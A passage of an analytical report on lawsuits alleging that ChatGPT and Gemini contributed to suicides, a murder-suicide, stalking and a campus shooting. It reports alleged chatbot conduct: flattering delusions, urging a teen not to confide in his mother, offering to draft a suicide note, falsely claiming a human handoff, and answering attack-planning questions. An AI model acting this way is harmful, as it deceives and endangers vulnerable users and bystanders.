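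Elsewhere on the same page, the firm makes the narrower, correct claim that it filed the first wrongful-death suit *against OpenAI*, but it did not file alone. According to the petition, the Tech Justice Law Project began preparing a suit against OpenAI in the summer of 2025, drew heavily on its work against Character.AI, and then filed the Raine case jointly with Edelson PC. The Project later left the case. The petition comes from a competitor with its own interest in the credit, but the firm does not mention a partner in its list.

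The firm's claim to the first copyright case is also wrong. Its suit against Anthropic dates from 2024, and The New York Times had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles in December 2023. The firm also says, more carefully, that it was "part of the team" behind the Anthropic settlement, which resolved the first copyright suit against an AI company that a court had certified as a class action. Its claims to the first cases about a homicide, stalking and a planned mass attack are more plausible, because the two rival organizations claim to have been first only with their suits against Character.AI.

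Being first helps a firm attract clients, because bereaved families looking for a lawyer are likely to call one they have read about. It matters more legally that the lawyers who sued Character.AI had tried to apply ordinary product liability to a chatbot before anyone sued OpenAI over a death.

### The other firms

The Social Media Victims Law Center, based in Seattle, was founded in 2021 to sue social media companies over harm to young people. Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, combines lawsuits with advocacy. On 6 November 2025 the two filed seven suits against OpenAI in California state courts. The Lanier Law Firm joined them in the suit over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. They then asked for a single judge to handle these cases together with Raine. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raine and Adams plaintiffs opposed it. The request led to JCCP 5431,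 the grouped proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted four new suits by Tech Justice Law and its partners on 14 October 2026, in addition to a dozen earlier ones. One, filed with the Social Media Victims Law Center, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law brought two others with the trial firm McKool Smith, for adults who say ChatGPT induced psychosis (Tech Justice Law, 2026). It expects the new cases to join the grouped proceeding.

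### How many suits are there?

The number of suits has grown quickly. In early November 2025, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits against AI companies, eight of them against OpenAI. By 4 September 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 50 suits over psychological harm, injury or death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

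The most recent overall count, from 15 October 2026, is around 80 suits against OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026). Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, compiles the site's tracker, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Tort Lawsuit Tracker* (2026). Lee calls the figure unofficial. It covers American tort suits (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence) and suits by state attorneys general, eight of whom sued on 14 October. The tracker has included defamation cases in the past, so the number of injury or death suits is probably somewhat lower.

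Edelson PC had filed 40 suits against OpenAI by then: the 37 for Tumbler Ridge families and survivors, plus Raine, Adams and Jane Doe. That is about half of Lee's total and close to three quarters of Dupré's narrower count from September.

Both shares make the firm look more dominant than it is, because 37 of its 40 suits arise from the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Without those, Edelson PC has three suits against OpenAI, compared with about sixteen for Tech Justice Law and its partners. The range of claims is still widening. In a case reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive.

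## What did the earlier suicide suits allege?

The first suits against OpenAI over deaths were about people who had died by suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of these on 26 August 2025, four and a half months after their son Adam died, and later plaintiffs reused much of its argument. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, dated 22 October 2025, gives the fullest version of the family's case. It contains long extracts from Adam's conversations, which his parents found on his devices after his death. OpenAI has publicly objected that the extracts are selective.

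### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked it about geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and in October he used it to study for his driving test. By November he was also discussing music, jiu-jitsu and Japanese comics with it. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious, and that his dog and his grandmother had recently died. ChatGPT offered to talk about it. His parents allege that it did not suggest that he see a mental health professional.

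In December he confided that, when his anxiety was bad, he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that there was no shame in this and that many anxious people find comfort in similar thoughts. A sympathetic counselor might have said something similar, but would then have tried to find out how much danger he was in, and might have called his parents.

The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered Adam's questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding details of crisis services. In March and early April he told it about several suicide attempts and sent photographs of his injuries. According to his parents, ChatGPT recognized what the photographs showed, sometimes suggested medical attention, and continued the conversation.

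The exchanges about his family may be the most damaging for OpenAI. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". After a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about his pain. When he then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. In his last days it told him he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write a note. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

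### The design choices the Raines blame

At the time, ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-4o, and the Raines say several of its features together made Adam dependent on it. Its memory, which was on by default, stored personal details and drew on them in later conversations. It wrote in the first person and expressed empathy. It was also sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". It tended to end its replies with an offer to continue, and nothing cut a conversation off, however long or dark it became. Many people like these features, which may not harm a user who is well, but the Raines argue that OpenAI knew some of its users were unwell.

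They also blame changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for certain kinds of content, including self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced them with rules that said ChatGPT should let users in distress "feel heard and understood", point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on extra care in risky situations.

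The Raines say OpenAI deliberately removed a rule that would have saved their son. They may be overstating what the old rule did. It covered "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", and a boy who writes that he is lonely and thinking of death is not obviously asking for that. The February rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the extracts are accurate, some of its replies to Adam broke the rules OpenAI had at the time, which would suggest that the training failed as well as, or instead of, the policy. By the family's own account, ChatGPT was already discussing methods in January, before the February change.

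There is better evidence that the safeguards weakened in long conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The complaint also cites OpenAI's safety report on a later model, GPT-5. In that report, GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but scored 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although people use ChatGPT in back-and-forth conversations.

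The family blames the weak testing on the rush to release the model. They allege that Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event the next day, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. This part of the complaint relies heavily on press reports and remarks by former employees, so the family will need documents or sworn testimony to prove it.

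### The monitoring figures

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems recorded Adam's decline as it happened. They flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning, and 67 percent of his conversations touched on mental health. ChatGPT's memory included his age and a statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline". The family says that he mentioned suicide 213 times and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

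The last comparison is striking but hard to interpret, because ChatGPT writes longer messages than most users do, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also counts as a mention. The flags are better evidence, although only 181 of the 377 scored above 50 percent confidence and 23 above 90 percent. It also matters where the scores came from. OpenAI lets outside developers use its moderation software, so the family's lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, and the family would still have to prove what OpenAI's systems did detect at the time.

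The last photograph Adam sent, a few hours before his death, scored zero for self-harm risk, so the software seems to have missed the danger altogether. This may still help the family, since a safety system that fails at such a moment is arguably defective. But the score makes it harder to argue that OpenAI saw everything, knew of the danger and did nothing.

The Raines do not allege that any employee read the conversations, whereas OpenAI admits that human reviewers looked at the account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

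### The seven claims

The Raines bring two claims of strict product liability, which do not require proof that OpenAI was careless. One is that GPT-4o's design was defective, and the other that OpenAI failed to warn users and parents of dangers it knew about or could have known about. The family also brings two negligence claims, one about design and one about warnings, which do require proof of carelessness.

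The Raines also bring a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that a person who had written ChatGPT's messages would have faced prosecution. In California, it is a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and it is also illegal to practice psychology without a license. Their wrongful-death claim is for their own loss, and a survival action lets them pursue the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived, including for his suffering before he died.

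The unfair-competition claim is against the OpenAI companies only. The other claims also name Altman, up to ten unidentified employees and up to ten unidentified investors.

The family wants damages, including punitive damages, and a refund of Adam's subscription fees. It also wants a court order that would change ChatGPT for everyone. The order would require OpenAI to verify users' ages, get parents' consent for minors, tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, automatically end conversations about suicide methods, and submit to quarterly independent audits. The family also wants OpenAI to delete models built from conversations it obtained from Adam and other minors without proper safeguards.

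Ending the conversation is the most debatable of these measures. It would have stopped ChatGPT from discussing methods with Adam, but it could also leave someone in crisis alone. In the letter that the Raines cite in support, clinicians recommend a slightly different measure, an immediate message that says ChatGPT is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and directs them to people who can.

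### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that in his last weeks he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and been ignored.

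The family's complaint partly supports the point about his history, since it includes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The family also acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources, though they call these perfunctory. The two sides therefore agree on more than their public statements suggest, but they disagree about how much a hundred referrals matter if ChatGPT went on to answer the questions anyway.

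The company also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. Its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, and users agreed not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth.

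This is the weakest part of OpenAI's answer. The company had written rules for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it can hardly call such use unforeseeable. Adam was a minor, and American law generally lets minors back out of contracts. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT suggested the pretext Adam later used to get past one of its refusals.

Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam, for using ChatGPT in the way it was built to be used. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint left out necessary context and that OpenAI had given the court the full transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material became public. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

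On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ended the case's separate schedule by adding it, over the family's objection, to JCCP 5431, the grouped proceeding in San Francisco. His order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime, and set no trial date. Around the start of December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in the grouped cases as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

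### The seven suits of November 2025

Four of the seven suits that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed on 6 November 2025 concern suicides. The article *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists the people who died as Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. In the other three suits, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin are suing on their own behalf, alleging that ChatGPT drew them into delusions.

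The allegations about Shamblin are the closest to those about Adam Raine. Shamblin's parents say ChatGPT romanticized his suicidal thinking, praised his preparations and repeatedly asked whether he was "ready" during a four-hour exchange just before he died. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm that summarized the suit, they also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there, then continued the conversation. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will find it difficult to defend as a matter of tone or judgment, because a young man in danger would have had reason to think help was coming.

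All four families accuse OpenAI of breaking the California law against aiding a suicide, and the Shamblins add manslaughter. These are civil suits, so the plaintiffs are relying on a rule that breaking a law meant to protect people can itself count as negligence. Under that rule, they would have to argue less about what a reasonable company would have done. But the suicide law applies to someone who *deliberately* helps or encourages a suicide, and it may be hard to show that OpenAI meant any user to die. The Raines cite the same law in their unfair-competition claim and face the same difficulty.

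All seven suits name OpenAI and Altman, and all concern the same version of ChatGPT. The lawyers, asking San Francisco Superior Court for a single judge, said this version fostered dependency through persistent memory, humanlike manners, flattery, pushing to continue the conversation and round-the-clock availability. The list matches the one in the Raine complaint almost word for word, which is unsurprising because the Tech Justice Law Project had helped file that case. The shared wording shows a common legal strategy, not seven independent findings that these features caused harm. The chat logs are better evidence because they came from people who had no known contact with one another.

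### The suits of 2026

By the end of February 2026, lawyers had told the court to expect new cases, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

Kristie Carrier sued in June over the death of her daughter Alice. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same seven claims as Raine, in the same order. Carrier appears to be the Canadian mother in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. If so, she filed in a California court, as the Tumbler Ridge families had in April. In another suit that summer, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and then encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled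 Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

The plaintiffs in the two October suits over psychosis are Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which announced the Habib case at the same time. The Habib case is probably the one described in Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), in which a father blames dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son. If that description is complete, the case will be harder to win than Raine, because discussing whether life has meaning is much further from encouraging a suicide than discussing how to carry one out. By 1 December the grouped proceeding had grown from 12 cases to 33.

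### Did ChatGPT cause the deaths?

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15 percent of its users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The company claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so that share would be just over a million people a week. At the 900 million it reported in February 2026, it would be 1.35 million.

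The estimate is rough. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that software sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag people who are not at risk. It will also miss people who hide their intentions. The figure is a count of users who had such conversations, most of whom do not die.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused any of the deaths. Roughly 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or about 13,500 a week. If a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT, and users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, about 1,350 of them would die by suicide in a typical week even if ChatGPT had no effect. In September 2025, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and died anyway. One would expect a number like that from ordinary suicide rates and a very popular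 product, and it would be much the same if ChatGPT had made things slightly worse or had prevented some deaths. The Raines present his estimate as an admission that OpenAI faces an epidemic.

The 0.15 percent estimate is more useful to the plaintiffs on the question of whether OpenAI could foresee that suicidal people would turn to ChatGPT. But OpenAI published it six months after Adam died, so the Raines would have to show what the company knew before then. They allege, on information and belief, that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024. If discovery produces that data, someone will have to separate a rise in the rate of crises from growth in the number of users.

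To find out whether ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide in general, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or similar users before and after a design change. In OpenAI's own tests, clinicians compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This suggests that a safer product was possible, at least by October 2025, but it does not measure how many people either model harmed. Clinicians judging the same answer also agreed on whether it was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

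In a California lawsuit over one person's death, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only one. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not defeat his parents' case. A company that knows some users are vulnerable can be responsible for making them worse. But courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, which they often treated as an independent act that broke the chain of cause and effect.

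Adam's parents argue that using ChatGPT more made him worse. He may also have used it more because he was getting worse, and both may be true. Logs showing that his use rose as he got worse aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, so the rise is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Particular exchanges are more revealing. If ChatGPT gave Adam information he did not have and he then acted on it, his parents can point to a direct link. His message about wanting someone to find out and stop him may be even stronger evidence, because it suggests a specific way he might have survived. OpenAI can answer that, by his own account, other people had already missed his appeals for help. The complaint describes one appeal, in which he tried to get his mother to notice an injury and believed she had not. A jury would have to decide whether his family would have understood the next sign if ChatGPT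 had not talked him out of leaving it.

The plaintiffs who survived can offer evidence that the bereaved families cannot. Doctors can examine Irwin, Brooks and Madden, compare their medical records from before and after they used ChatGPT, and ask whether their delusions faded once they stopped using it. OpenAI's lawyers can also question them.

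## What did the other suits over killings and threats to others allege?

In December 2025 lawyers began to bring cases in which a chatbot user had killed, threatened or planned to attack other people. In the earlier suicide suits, the plaintiffs had said that a chatbot worsened an unhappy person's state of mind. The plaintiffs in the first of the new cases make a similar claim, but say the user's delusions led him to kill his mother. In the latest case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT also answered practical questions from a man planning an attack.

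### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In early August 2025 he beat and strangled her and then killed himself, according to the police account in Fortune (2025).

The estates of Adams and Soelberg filed separate suits. First County Bank, the executor for Adams, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025, represented by Edelson PC. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) lists the defendants as OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft, and OpenAI's employees and investors. About three weeks later, Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in San Francisco through a different firm, Hagens Berman, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked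 murder-suicide*.

The bank alleges that over several months ChatGPT deepened Soelberg's paranoia, confirmed his belief that his mother was a threat to him, and convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he had uncovered a conspiracy to fake an alien invasion, that someone had put computer chips in his brain, and that his love had given the program a soul. Later it allegedly told him that his friends were trying to kill him and that his mother was spying on him and had already tried to kill him. Lyons acknowledges that he had struggled with alcohol, had gone through a divorce in 2018, and was "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him. OpenAI will probably use that phrase to argue that he was already ill.

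Both estates mainly attack ChatGPT's design, which they say led it to flatter and agree with a man who needed someone to contradict him. Lyons's claims include negligence, failure to warn and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. The bank is suing for wrongful death. Its lawyers present the suit as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

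The two estates need to prove many of the same facts but face different legal problems. OpenAI blamed Adam Raine for misusing ChatGPT and breaking its terms of use. It can't say that about Adams, because her estate is suing over someone else's conversations. But the bank has to explain why OpenAI owed any duty of care to a woman who was not the user. Lyons can show a duty more easily, but she is asking a jury to compensate the estate of a man who killed his mother.

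The bank also lacks much of the evidence, whereas Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his devices. The bank alleges that OpenAI is withholding Soelberg's complete chat history and says OpenAI has cited a separate confidentiality agreement as the reason, according to Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, a summary of other outlets' reporting. It also cites the technology site Ars Technica as reporting that OpenAI has no clear policy on what happens to a user's data after death. The account was Soelberg's, so his mother's estate has no obvious right to it, and OpenAI may have a real privacy argument. But OpenAI complained in the Raine case that the family had quoted selectively, and that complaint would be weak here if OpenAI holds the missing messages. Such disputes are normally settled through discovery.

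OpenAI first responded to Lyons's suit in March 2026 by asking the federal judge to dismiss it because it largely repeated the bank's (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April, without having to consider what ChatGPT had told Soelberg, so both suits can continue. The bank's suit is now part of JCCP 5431, the grouped proceeding in San Francisco.

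### The stalking victim who wrote to OpenAI

OpenAI allegedly had far more warning in a case where nobody died. A San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe filed the suit on 9 April 2026. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe after months of heavy ChatGPT use that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. GPT-4o allegedly called his work a "remarkable breakthrough", told him powerful forces were watching him, and treated helicopters near his home as surveillance.

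In July 2025 Doe urged him to see a mental health professional. He replied by email that ChatGPT scored him as "a level 10 in sanity". He added that it used to tell him he was metabolically unwell, but that this changed after "thousands of hours" of his input. If he was right, ChatGPT's responses at first contradicted him and changed because of his repeated input, which would fit OpenAI's admission that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations.

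He then used ChatGPT to write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about Doe, and sent such material to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. One report gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96 percent and her 26 percent. Some used an invented citation style that referred to the American Psychological Association. Doe does not need to prove how ChatGPT affected his mind for this part of the case, because he was sending people text that ChatGPT had written. She says he could not have produced so many reports, or made them look so authoritative, without it. OpenAI could argue that a determined stalker can write his own reports.

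Her account of what OpenAI knew rests largely on emails, some of which she has only because the man blind-copied her on them:

- On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and the same day the company upheld the ban "after carefully reviewing" the account.
- On 29 August it told him that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologized and restored it.
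- Over the next two days he wrote to OpenAI's Trust and Safety Team about his subscription and linked to a report that named Doe. OpenAI's reply on 31 August was about how to log in. He wrote back that he was working on 215 scientific papers and begged the company to call him about "a matter of life or death". Doe says OpenAI did not intervene and restored his full paid access.
- On 13 November Doe wrote to the company herself, named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI answered the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more.

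If the emails are genuine, OpenAI will find this sequence hard to explain. The complaint's evidence of what the company's staff saw is weaker. Her lawyers acknowledge in a footnote that Doe does not have the chat logs. They say that a human reviewer restored the account even though it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But they took those titles from a screenshot the man sent Doe around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. Elsewhere they treat the titles as a sign that he got worse after the account was restored, so the reviewer may never have seen them.

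The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds, because the man had a theory that mothers with sleep apnea suffocate their babies in the womb, and several of the files he listed for OpenAI were about it. "Violence list expansion" is harder to explain innocently. The complaint does not identify the messages that triggered the weapons flag, so the flag may have been a false alarm.

Doe's November message is better evidence. She told OpenAI who the man was, what he was doing with ChatGPT, and that it was making him "more extreme and unpredictable". She described harassment and humiliation but not a threat to her life, and the explicit threats she quotes came later. In a voicemail on 31 December he warned that she might not walk away "with your legs intact", and the same day he used ChatGPT to encode a message about her disappearance. OpenAI can say it had no report of planned violence,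 but a company that takes a stalking complaint seriously would at least look at the account, and Doe alleges that nobody did.

The police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He was not mentally fit to stand trial, so the court ordered him to a psychiatric facility. The state failed to move him there in time, and on 8 April the court ordered his release. Doe sued the next day.

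Five of her six claims also appear in Raine: negligence, three claims over ChatGPT's design and warnings, and one under the Unfair Competition Law. The sixth is negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. This claim fits her case because OpenAI cut off the man's access to ChatGPT and then restored it. She wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to act promptly on reports of stalking, document its reasons before reversing a safety flag, and stop ChatGPT from producing clinical-style assessments of identifiable people.

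In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it was working with mental health clinicians to improve ChatGPT's responses "in sensitive moments", but this does not explain why it restored the account.

Doe also asked for an emergency order requiring OpenAI to block the man's account, prevent him from opening new ones, tell her if he tried to get back in, and preserve the complete logs, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. Within days, a San Francisco judge ruled that the account should stay blocked, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported. Such an order protects a plaintiff while her case goes on, but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

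### Gemini and the plan for an attack near Miami airport

Soelberg allegedly killed because of a delusion, but neither estate is reported to claim that ChatGPT helped him plan the killing. In *Gavalas v. Google*, Joel Gavalas alleges that a chatbot supplied both a delusion and a plan. He sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 4 March 2026 (Agraz, 2026, *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide*).

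His son Jonathan, who lived in Florida, allegedly fell in love with Google's Gemini. Angelo (2026) reports that Jonathan came to believe it was a "fully-sentient artificial super intelligence" and that he had a special role in freeing it. His father says Gemini convinced him to stage a "mass casualty event" near Miami International Airport, and later to kill himself. Jonathan died on 2 October 2025.

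It is unclear how close he came to an attack. Edelson PC, which represents his father, says Gemini led him to "attempt" one. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* says he planned one at the airport itself. The difference between planning and attempting an attack matters less in this suit than it would in a criminal prosecution, because Joel Gavalas is suing over his son's death, not over an injury to anyone at the airport.

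The case is legally closer to Raine than to Adams. Jonathan was Google's own user, so his father does not have to show that the company owed a duty to strangers. The planned attack still helps the father's case, because a jury may more readily call a product defective if it allegedly sent a deluded man to kill people.

Gemini comes from Google, so if the plaintiffs are right about both products, the problem can't be limited to GPT-4o or OpenAI's rush to release it. The similarity of the two complaints doesn't show much, though, because the same firm represents Gavalas and the Adams estate and would naturally describe their cases in similar terms. There is no reported ruling on whether Google has to face the claims.

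### The Florida State University shooting

The suits over the Florida State University shooting contain the most detailed allegations that a chatbot helped someone prepare an attack. Just before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire at the student union in Tallahassee. He killed Tiru Chabba, an employee of the food service company Aramark, and Robert Morales, the university's dining director, and wounded at least five other people. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, with murder and attempted murder. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), his trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026, and the evidence included more than 200 AI messages.

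The Florida State shooting happened almost ten months before the one at Tumbler Ridge, but the suits over it came later. The first Tumbler Ridge suits date from March and April 2026, and Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, filed the first known Florida State suit on 10 May. Madison Askins, a bystander whom the gunman wounded, sued on 14 July. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reported a suit by another survivor, Reese Gourley, in late August. Elizabeth Mall sued the same defendants as Askins (*Elizabeth Mall v. OpenAI Foundation*, opening page). All four Florida State suits are in federal court. A lawyer for Morales's widow, Betty, promised a suit "very soon", according to Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Lawsuit planned against ChatGPT over alleged link to accused FSU gunman*.

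The Tumbler Ridge cases may have encouraged the plaintiffs, but unlike the Adams estate and Doe, the plaintiffs also had Ikner's chat logs, which Florida investigators had obtained. *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) quotes from them at length.

Joshi alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT for months, both for help with homework, workouts and dating and to talk about Nazism, terrorism and school shootings. He told it that he was lonely, depressed and struggling. It advised him to find a therapist, but Joshi says it gave him a suicide hotline only twice, though he asked many questions about suicide. When he uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, ChatGPT identified them and explained how to use them. It also told him how many victims a school shooting usually needs to make the national news. On the day of the attack, it answered his questions about what would happen if there were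 a shooting at Florida State, and then about what would happen to the shooter.

Ikner also asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT said weekday lunchtimes. The shooting began at 11:57, within the hours ChatGPT had given. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reported that the state authorities had described ChatGPT as advising on the time and place "to maximize victims". The exchange Joshi quotes is milder. Ikner asked an ordinary question about a campus building, and ChatGPT's answer mentioned meals and social events. A student there probably already had a fair idea of when the union was busiest.

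The evidence about the guns has a similar gap. Joshi says Ikner used ChatGPT in his car, shortly before the attack, to learn how to load and operate a shotgun. By her own account, the shotgun did not fire, and he used a handgun instead. Her most dramatic example of last-minute help therefore did not lead to a death, though this does not defeat her case, because ChatGPT had allegedly explained the handgun too.

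Joshi's better argument is about the conversations as a whole. A novelist or a criminology student might ask any one of these questions, but someone who asks nearly all of them, uploads photographs of real guns and then asks about a shooting at his own university is much more alarming. Joshi says any "thinking human" would have seen the danger. She adds that ChatGPT could carry information from one conversation to another, because it remembered that Ikner had recently become a Christian. That doesn't show that OpenAI had a safety system that used this memory.

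Joshi's claim that ChatGPT fed Ikner's "delusions" is less convincing. She writes that it should have intervened when he was "plainly exhibiting paranoia, delusion, fixation, and hostility", a phrase that appears word for word in Doe's complaint, filed a month earlier. Doe describes her former boyfriend's delusions in detail, but Joshi's extracts show a lonely young man with extreme political interests, not someone who had lost touch with reality. If that picture is right, the Florida State case differs substantially from the earlier ones, because ChatGPT would have mattered mainly by giving useful answers to a man whose purpose it failed to detect.

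Joshi argues that OpenAI should have detected the danger in Ikner's conversations, which she complains ChatGPT never flagged for a person to review. She does not allege that anyone at the company knew about him. She claims negligence and gross negligence, and argues that OpenAI took on a special duty to the public when it promised to develop AI for the benefit of "all of humanity". She also accuses it of rushing its safety tests, although some of her examples concern models released that same month, which can have had little effect on months of earlier conversations. She is also suing Ikner, but not Altman.

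Askins does name Altman. *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) treats flattery, personality, memory and the referral of dangerous chats to human reviewers as design features that OpenAI controls. On the referrals, she relies on a description of the review process that OpenAI published in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so she will have to show that the process already existed in April. She also says Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That will be hard to prove, because he got the guns from his stepmother and instructions for common firearms are easy to find. Joshi claims only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor.

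OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the shooting a tragedy but said "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime", as quoted in International Business Times UK's *'If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges'*. The company asked the Florida court to throw out one of the suits, apparently Joshi's, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Its argument that it could not have known is stronger here than in Doe's case, where OpenAI had closed the account and then received a complaint from the victim. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, as reported in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. There is no reported decision on the motion.

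### Florida's criminal investigation

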